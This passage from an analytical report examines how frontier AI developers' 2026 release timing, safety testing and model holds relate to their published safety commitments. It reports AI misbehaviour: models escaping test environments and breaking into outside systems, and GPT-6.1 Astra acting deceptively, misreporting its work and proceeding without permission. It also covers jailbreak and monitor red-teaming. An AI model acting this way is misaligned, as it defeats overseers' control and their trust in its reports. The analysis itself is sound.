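| Supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI | Low | 0 of 16 |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | Medium | 84% on average, among the eight companies with such models |
| Sharing information with other companies | Medium | 9 of 16 |
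| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Medium | 34% on average |
| Testing for every risk on the White House list | High | 2 of 16 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | High | 2 of 16 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | High | 2 of 16 |
| Securing model weights | High | 17% on average |

The low-cost items average 73%, the medium-cost ones 58% and the high-cost ones 14%. The real differences are probably smaller, because most of these items come from the top or bottom of the ranking. Secrecy also explains part of the gap, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security or of what they tell governments.

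Cost alone doesn't explain all the scores in the table. Helping citizens understand AI costs little, yet no company earned the point for it. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage companies to report what their models can do, so the benefit to a company of keeping a promise probably matters as much as the cost. The Seoul commitments fit this explanation too. Writing a safety framework costs very little, but at least eight companies that had promised one had not published it by December 2025, perhaps because few of their customers asked for one.

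Anthropic's own promises are a better test for releases, because they differ more in cost.

| Promise | Likely cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | Staff time | Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6 |
| Add ASL-3 safeguards when a model might need them | Work across the company and some frustrated customers | Anthropic added them in May 2025, after relaxing the security standard |
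| Pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | Potentially years without a new model | Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause |

Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable but warned that the burden of higher levels might not be. Karnofsky goes further and doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Williams and Freund also thought a pause was unlikely, even while the promise was in force. The month-long training delay in 2026 shows that Anthropic will sometimes make a substantial sacrifice for security, though a month is far less than the years Karnofsky had in mind.

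A company can also revise a promise that is expensive to keep, rather than keep it or break it. Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion, openly breaking a promise to pause would cost $1 billion in lost trust, and rewriting the policy beforehand would cost $200 million. The company would rewrite the policy. If it had promised only to publish a report that costs $1 million, it would publish the report. On this reasoning, outright violations should be rare and revisions common, as they have been at Anthropic. An audit that compares a company's conduct only with its current policy would therefore miss most of the promises that failed.

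### Does a revision break a promise?

Critics see these revisions as evidence that safety promises give way to competition. Anthropic's stated argument partly supports this view, since it said it dropped the commitment to pause because more careless developers might overtake it. The timing also looks bad, because the change came two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments and would have attracted much more attention than a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release.

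Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. When he helped METR develop the idea in 2023, METR's published proposal already suggested an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He wants people to judge each change on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. He also denies that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, saying he spent about a year pushing for this revision.

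Changing a policy openly, with reasons, is different from deceiving people about it. But Anthropic did benefit from a promise that sounded firmer than it was, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. Employees, customers or officials who relied on the promise could reasonably feel misled, even if nobody intended it. Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more favourable. They concluded that admitting the constraints was better than keeping the commitment and then either not following it or using the exception.

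Forecasters need to estimate how long a promise will last, even if they leave the moral question open. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about once every four months. Most of the revisions were minor, and some added new duties, such as regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Still, at that rate, a promise about a model expected in two years has to remain in place through several more revisions. If a forecaster thinks a promise has a 60% chance of still being in force when its condition is met, and an 80% chance that the company will then keep it, the chance that the company acts as promised because of the policy is 48%. Both probabilities should be much higher for a safeguard that the company already uses and can maintain at low cost.

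## Release timing and safety testing under competition

Release dates are useful evidence of how developers react to one another because, unlike safety policies, they can't be changed afterward. If rivals' launches cluster more than they would by chance, or if developers test less when rivals are close, competition is probably affecting releases, regardless of published plans.

### The first week of September 2026

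Four frontier developers released models within three days at the start of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) relays a CNBC report in which people in and around the industry disagreed about the cause. Sam Altman said that developers were all speeding up, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, didn't think the timing was a coincidence. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the startup Farsight, said that companies could learn of each other's plans because gossip travels quickly and because they rent computing from the same few suppliers and can watch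 how much is available.

Rivals had little need for gossip about Astra, because OpenAI was already writing about the model in public. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, the newsletter Latent Space described a "familiar window" for other developers to take attention before Astra's launch in *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1*. The newsletter expected Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 to follow. Google launched the next day, while xAI took about three more weeks.

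Three rivals launched just before a widely expected model, which looks like preemption. But Faro also pointed out that most of the week's releases, unlike Astra, were updates to existing models. Developers can probably move an update by a few days much more easily than a flagship, so the rivals could have timed their updates around Astra without bringing forward any major model.

### How much clustering would chance produce?

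Suppose four developers each make eight major releases a year on random dates. Each developer's three rivals then make 24 releases a year, or an average of 24 × 7/365 = 0.46 in the seven days from three days before a launch to three days after it. The chance that they make none in that time is e^(−0.46), or 63%, so each launch has a 37% chance of falling within three days of a rival's release. About 12 of the four developers' 32 launches a year would do so by chance alone.

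How often launches fall close together depends heavily on which companies count as rivals. Between the start of 2026 and 22 September, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, according to the Chinese AI outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Ten leading Chinese developers released at least 28 more. If OpenAI and all ten Chinese developers count as Anthropic's rivals, an Anthropic launch has a 59% chance of falling close to a rival's. Crowded weeks aren't new. Fortune (2024) called them almost humdrum after Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 all released models within several days.

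The releases in the first week of September were more unusual than a single pair of releases close together. If four developers named in advance each made eight releases a year at random times, all four would launch within the same three days only about once in 180 years. But nobody named these four in advance. If any four of eight comparable developers would have seemed just as striking, such a cluster would be 70 times as frequent, or about once every two and a half years. If only wholly new models count, the week may contain just one release, and so no cluster to explain.

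Developers don't choose release dates at random. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), which tracked release dates, found that the longest gap between releases fell in the winter break of December 2025 and January 2026. Because of quiet periods, launches are closer together during the rest of the year. Developers may also prefer certain weekdays. This doesn't affect the 37% figure, because any seven days contain one of each weekday, but it makes same-day launches much more likely. If rivals release 24 models a year on random dates, a given launch has a 6% chance of sharing its day with one of them. If everyone launches between Tuesday and Thursday, the chance is 14%.

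### A permutation test

Developers also space out their own launches. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measured how long each leading US developer took to beat its own best score on each of a set of benchmarks. The typical wait ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the fastest.

Regular launch schedules can make coincidences seem much less likely than they are. If two developers each launch every 50 days, and the offset between their schedules is random, there is a 14% chance that all seven of one developer's launches in a year fall within three days of a launch by the other. Once the first pair falls that close, the rest must too, and 7 of the 50 possible offsets put them that close. Treating the seven launches as independent, each with a 7 in 50 chance, would wrongly give a probability of about one in a million.

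A permutation test can check whether rival developers release models close together more often than independent schedules would produce. The analyst counts how many releases have a rival's release within three days, then shifts each developer's whole calendar by a random number of weeks, keeping the gaps between its launches unchanged, and counts again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the shifted calendars contain at least as many such releases as the real ones. If only 1% do, independent schedules are a poor explanation. Shifting by whole weeks preserves each developer's favourite weekdays, and limiting the shifts to about a month keeps holidays roughly in place.

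No published study appears to have tested whether frontier model releases cluster in time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) provides a usable calendar, listing 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to study how share prices move around them. If those releases are spread over the 28 months of the paper's usage data, about five would fall close to another release by chance. The test could detect only strong clustering, because the actual number would have to be more than twice that to stand out clearly.

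Whoever runs the test also has to decide which date counts as the release. Commey recommends recording when a developer announces a model, when it offers access through its own service, when it publishes the weights and when particular groups of users can run the model. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but released the weights eleven days later. With a three-day window, the choice of date could determine whether another model's release counts as close to Kimi K3's.

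Even a clear result could reflect a shared cause instead of racing. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday in July 2026. But the US government had restricted access to GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, so OpenAI couldn't choose the date freely.

The order of releases could help separate these explanations. Releases should cluster in the days before a rival's launch if developers expect it and try to preempt it, and in the days after if the launch surprises them and they respond. S&P Global (2026) describes a cluster of releases in late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as a response to Google's Gemini 3. Frontier models take more than a few weeks to build, so any developer that responded must have brought forward a model that was nearly ready.

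### The cost of a late or crowded release

If developers react to rivals' release dates, they should gain something by it. Liu and colleagues provide the best available measurements of any such gain in their study of adapted models on Hugging Face. They took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and traced the adapted versions that others released within a year. After removing probable spam, they had adapted versions of 805 base models.

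Researchers found that adapted versions of a base model received about 3% fewer likes for each month later they were released. They also found that when twice as many adapted versions of the same base model came out in the same week, each received about 4.5% fewer likes, roughly the same decline as from releasing six weeks later. The decline with later release appeared in 11 of the 12 monthly groups of base models. The decline with crowding was less consistent, appearing in 10 groups and reaching statistical significance in seven.

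These estimates compare models with similar numbers of downloads, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of a model's potential. But downloads also depend on when a model comes out. If releasing in a crowded week reduces a model's downloads as well as its likes, the comparison understates the harm.

Taken at face value, the results favor avoiding crowded weeks. A developer that waited two weeks would lose about 1.5% of its likes but gain about 4.5% if the later week had half as many competing releases. Frontier developers that wanted attention and faced the same trade-off would spread out their launches.

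Frontier developers may face a different trade-off from developers who adapt open models. Everyone adapting an open model can start on the day it comes out, and adapting one is cheap. Frontier developers start at different times and spend months on each model, so few of them can choose among many launch weeks. They also sell to customers who compare products directly. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at a price 40% below its predecessor's, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about half the earlier price, as 新智元 reported. If either developer had waited two weeks for a quieter moment, customers would have compared its old price with its rival's new one. Likes on Hugging Face don't measure that disadvantage or whether early releases were less safe.

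### Smaller leads, different strengths

How much a developer loses by launching second also depends on how similar the rival's model is. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examined this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using data from LM Arena, a site that rates models based on users' votes for the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time.

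Raman and colleagues' data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Over roughly that period, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every extra 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next release gained about 4.8 points more. This pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

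But the models still had different strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had a different profile. Most of these differences fluctuated, but 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Usage also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, where the effective number of developers sharing the traffic rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

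These findings have opposite implications for the preemption game. Smaller gaps make it more likely that a rival will soon match an unreleased model, which is a reason to hurry. Lasting differences in strengths reduce the loss from coming second, because customers who want good code won't all leave for a model that writes better fiction. The study doesn't measure release dates, so it can't show which effect is larger. Raman and colleagues also don't claim that leaderboards cause models to converge. Developers could catch up just by learning from each other's published work.

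### Less time for safety tests

In July 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had pressed its safety team to finish testing GPT-4o in one week to meet a May launch date that its leaders had set. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

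In April 2025, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That could be true, since software can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it is less reassuring for tests that depend on people finding new kinds of attack.

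Documents from developers and testers allow a partial check. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to collect the testing periods disclosed in these documents, then spot-checked the results.

| Model | Launch | Time outside testers had before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Unknown, but OpenAI began recruiting testers about seven months before |
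| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two and a half months, with testing continuing until late June |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Between 15 days and three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |
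| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days for UK government testers, a week for US ones |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days |

Testing periods had mostly fallen from months to days by September 2024, before the Financial Times report. Since then, OpenAI's periods have varied between six days and three weeks without a clear trend. GPT-4o's two and a half months are consistent with the employees' account of a rushed week, because outside testers worked on a series of unfinished versions and the rushed week concerned OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks. The table has gaps because developers often don't disclose how long testers had, and its figures come from different organisations doing different work.

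These testing periods are short by the standard European regulators have endorsed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Among the models released since September 2024, only GPT-5 came close. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch and spent three weeks on the evaluation. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

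Frequent releases make long tests harder to fit in. By 新智元's count, Anthropic released a model every 26 days on average from July to late September 2026. At that pace, outside testers who spent 20 business days (28 calendar days) on each model would have to start on the next one before finishing the last. A developer could solve this by hiring more testers or testing minor updates less thoroughly, and neither would mean that it had become careless.

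It is harder to show whether competition caused the shorter tests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe development when people played a simplified two-player race. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence on the question is limited. In the table, GPT-5 had the longest recent test even though OpenAI had strong rivals in August 2025. A proper study would compare each testing period with how close the developer's rivals were to launching, and a dozen models are too few for that.

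The 2026 releases give mixed evidence. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute couldn't verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI had no duty to wait for the institute's approval and released the model anyway.

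Two months later, OpenAI reported a more thorough process for its new model. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it had tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release and would keep testing them during a limited preview. The government's restriction on access gave OpenAI time for this testing that a normal launch might not have allowed. METR (2026) received a version of the model without its usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

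Testers have also begun to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though they couldn't query the model involved. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host more such assessments. If these ran continuously, as the paper recommends, launch dates would put less pressure on evaluators, because they could study a model long before its release and continue afterwards.

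Visible safeguards also became stricter during the crowded September week. Tauschek and Wong (2026), in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched with tighter controls on advanced cyber capabilities. Safety work had even delayed Astra, since OpenAI had paused some of its training. Competition may therefore shorten the time for tests without leading developers to drop safeguards that customers and governments can see. Astra's launch didn't end the argument inside OpenAI. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns" in AI research and deployment, according to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*

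### Anthropic's launches before its listing

Delaying a release for longer testing costs a developer money, and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus allows a rough estimate of how much. The company's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $59 million a day. Anthropic credits new models with raising sales. If they had produced all of that growth, delaying them by a week would have cost about $410 million, or 2.4% of the quarter's revenue. The actual cost would probably have been lower, because some of the growth would have come from new customers for older models.

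The same prospectus lists both the postponed training run and models that outpace the company's safeguards as risks, so investors could lose money if Anthropic is too cautious or not cautious enough. Companies write these lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they include unlikely events as well as likely ones. The warnings show that Anthropic sees a trade-off between speed and safety, but not which it will choose for a particular launch.

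Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, after an unusually busy autumn of releases: Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The listing may have influenced this timing, since a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to show investors its best products, but the dates are weak evidence that it did. Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the actual listing. The September launches were close to the expected one, as Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* reported that in August people expected the offering in September or early October. Almost any launch that autumn would have been close to one date or the other.

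Anthropic's ordinary schedule explains some of the dates just as well. It released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days apart. Repeating that gap, without considering the listing, gives 19 September for the next Opus, which came out on 22 September. The method works less well for Fable. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, so another twelve weeks would have put Fable 5.2 on 24 November, just after the listing. Anthropic released it on 9 November, 15 days earlier. The company might have hurried to launch before its shares started trading, but it was also releasing models of every kind more often than in the spring.

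The November date would have been an unremarkable coincidence. If Anthropic launched a model every 26 days regardless of the listing, there was a 38% chance that a launch would fall in the ten days before the listing. If the company was determined to launch in that period, the chance was close to 100%, or about 2.6 times as high. Someone who had put the chance of such deliberate timing at 20% should therefore raise it to about 39%.

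OpenAI had reportedly postponed its own listing until 2027, but it still released Astra on 3 September, Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A developer can therefore release several models in a month without an imminent listing. Last Week in AI (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's late-September launches as a race to offer smarter and cheaper models. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, so its schedule doesn't show what either company would have done without the other. Anthropic's next few months should be more informative. If it brought launches forward to impress investors, it should have fewer models ready after 19 November, and the gaps between its launches should lengthen.

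## Models withheld or restricted in 2026

A developer that finishes a model but withholds it from customers appears to give up sales. Its safety plans and commercial incentives should then favor opposite decisions, which they rarely do in an ordinary launch. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held models back in 2026, and these decisions allow the most direct comparison of the plan rule with the incentive rule, provided that waiting hurt the companies commercially.

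Developers had withheld models before 2026. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 because it could generate fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares that decision with Anthropic's seven years later. Anthropic had a model comparable to ChatGPT in the spring of 2022 but didn't offer it to the public. When it launched the first Claude, only approved users could get access, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

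Developers may withhold a model for commercial reasons rather than out of caution. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but never released it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model and that it worked well, but that the company used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* explains why that could make commercial sense. Anthropic charged five times as much for text from the previous Opus as for text from Sonnet, because large models are expensive to run. If Sonnet could match most of Opus's abilities, few customers would pay the higher price.

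### Four explanations for a hold

A developer might hold a model back because its safety plan requires it, because waiting is good for business, because officials want it to, or because it fears being held liable for damage. Each explanation implies a prediction that a forecaster could have recorded beforehand.

| Explanation | When the hold should begin | Who should still get access | When the hold should end |
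|---|---|---|---|
| Stated safety plan | When the model meets a condition the developer has already published | Whoever the plan allows | When the promised safeguards work |
| Commercial advantage | When the model is too weak, too expensive to serve, too easy to copy or more valuable in-house | The company's own staff and its most valuable customers | When costs fall or a rival is about to launch |
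| Government pressure | After an official request, or shortly before a review or meeting | Users whom officials accept | When officials agree |
| Fear of liability | After an incident that could lead to lawsuits | Customers the company has vetted and has contracts with | When the company can show that it took reasonable care |

A safety reason that a company gives on the day of the announcement doesn't count as a plan here. A company can give a safety reason for a decision it made on other grounds, and a forecaster couldn't have used that reason to predict the decision.

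### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model could find very large numbers of software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that when researchers asked an early version to try to break out of a sealed test environment, it succeeded and emailed one of them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing.

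Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement. That is at the short end of the 9 to 15 weeks that *The Oracle's Gambit* gave for a single vulnerability. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold could have begun before the April announcement, since a company usually has a working model before it announces one. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, and outsiders can't measure the lead. But OpenAI was already finishing a similar model in April, so a lead of several months is believable, and a developer with a lead that short loses a lot of it by waiting.

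Anthropic's scaling policy would have given a forecaster no basis for predicting this decision. After the February rewrite, the company's remaining promises to delay covered AI that could take over or greatly speed up research, but not AI that was skilled at hacking. Anthropic cited safety as its reason, but its published conditions did not require the decision.

The incentive rule, applied over two or three quarters, would have wrongly predicted a general release in the spring. Commentators soon suggested that waiting might be profitable. Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run, as it was reportedly preparing to sell shares. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as letting AI companies control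 the models best at hacking, still make money from them, and help decide which defenders got the best tools.

Those benefits are real, but they don't explain why Anthropic put a similar model on general sale nine weeks later. Protection from copying doesn't explain it either, because competitors can train on the answers of any public model. A shortage of chips could explain why the hold began and ended, but not why Anthropic chose its first users for their work in software security.

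Concern about liability predicts Anthropic's April decision to restrict access to the model about as well as concern for safety does, because both give a company reason to keep a tool that can be used for attacks away from people it doesn't know. An unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Officials seem to have played a larger part in the summer. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says that the US government pulled Fable and Mythos in June and was involved when the model came back in July. One blogger's account is weak evidence, although the government did restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at about that time. If the account is right, officials interrupted a release that Anthropic had already chosen to make, and government pressure would explain some of the model's absence in the summer but not the decision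 in April.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's restrictions began after agents running on a different model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August.

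On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

News reports and OpenAI's posts differ on when Astra received its rating and how widely it was released. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* dates the rating to launch day, while OpenAI's posts date it to 1 September. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes a release limited to vetted participants, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted only the most advanced hacking capabilities. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders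 through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The slow rollout annoyed users, and Altman apologised.

The plan rule did best in this case. OpenAI had promised in its framework since 2025 that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A forecaster who knew in July how capable Astra was would have predicted a slowdown, stricter safeguards and a later launch, and all three happened. OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards met the framework's standard, rather than trying to invoke the clause that lets it relax its requirements when a competitor releases a dangerous system.

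Some of this credit is undeserved. The two-week pause followed a break-in by other models, so the framework's threshold didn't trigger it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, so it was revising the rules while applying them. Few outsiders could have known in July that the condition was about to apply.

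Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps to separate the influence of OpenAI's plan on its slowdown from that of liability and government pressure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists Anthropic's 30 July disclosure that its own models had hacked three organisations. Anthropic therefore had much the same reasons as OpenAI to fear lawsuits or government action that August. But it said on 14 August that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking, while Anthropic's promises to delay didn't cover hacking. Their different responses fit their different policies, though OpenAI's incident was also more notorious.

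A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is evidence that the government did not order the delay, though a company may delay a release voluntarily to avoid such an order. Fear of liability better explains the pause in training than the restrictions at launch. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems and expand monitoring, as a company would if it feared being blamed for a second break-in.

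Astra had no public release date before 7 August, so the 27 days until launch are an upper limit on the delay after the announcement, and some of that time would have gone into ordinary preparation. Limiting the hacking features probably lost OpenAI little business, because most customers don't write exploits. The new monitors were a greater commercial sacrifice, because OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, and any paying customer could notice such disruptions.

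Commercial incentives can also explain moderate restraint. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies were trying in September to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A serious accident just before a share sale would have cost far more than four weeks of Astra's revenue.

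OpenAI's tests suggest that the safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking exercise, Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

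### A second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. It suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had more precautions in place.

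Three days later, the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said this was not the model that had escaped, so the training pause and the cancelled launch were separate decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

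This hold was not clearly predictable from OpenAI's framework, because the framework covers dangerous capabilities and Jain's complaint was about honesty and obedience in everyday work. On 1 September, OpenAI had written of its "willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient", which favours a hold but doesn't specify which test results would lead to one.

Given the test results, the incentive rule could also have predicted the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. A business won't hand long tasks to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, and OpenAI could be liable if the agent damaged a customer's systems. OpenAI also had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) mentions GPT-6.1 Sol among that week's launches. The hold is therefore weaker evidence than it seems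 that safety plans predict releases, because OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the model.

Government pressure may have influenced when OpenAI announced the hold, but Jain's detailed account of the failed tests makes it an unlikely reason for the decision. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất do lo ngại về an toàn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. But OpenAI's developer conference was also on 29 September, and it may explain the timing, since developers there would have asked about the model.

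### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's hold was the shortest. On 30 September, it unveiled Gemini 4 Argon but gave access only to its own teams and vetted partners in the Fairwind Program, its scheme for cybersecurity defenders. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, said that this gave Google more confidence and put the model in defenders' hands as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and subscribers 13 days later, on 13 October, according to the model's entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* is also dated 13 October, a Tuesday, but puts the launch on a Wednesday. Google still gives only vetted defenders access to a version without restrictions on hacking.

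Google had said in September that access would widen in phases, starting with paying customers, so the plan rule would have predicted the order correctly but given no date. The incentive rule would have predicted a very short wait, because Google had just cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model it once promised for June, and badly needed a flagship. (3.5 Pro's slippage is therefore now undefined, like that of Claude 3.5 Opus.) Announcing Argon before it was on sale also let Google compete for attention in a week when Anthropic and OpenAI launched models.

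A chip shortage is a poor explanation for the wait, because Google then sold Argon at half price until the end of November. Government vetting is more plausible, because Google was taking part in a voluntary US review of models before release, which would be expected to cause a gap of this kind. Liability could explain why Google doesn't give strangers the unrestricted version, especially as it had disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Google gave up so little by waiting only 13 days that none of the four explanations can be ruled out.

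### The pacing essays and Anthropic's November measures

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and international cooperation. Altman and Musk publicly agreed, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears over misuse*.

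The plan rule only works if the forecaster reads the plan closely, and one who took Amodei's essay as a plan to release less would have predicted badly. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This fits Amodei's request, which was for time to make models safe and explicitly not for a halt to training.

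Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, described what Anthropic was doing on its own:

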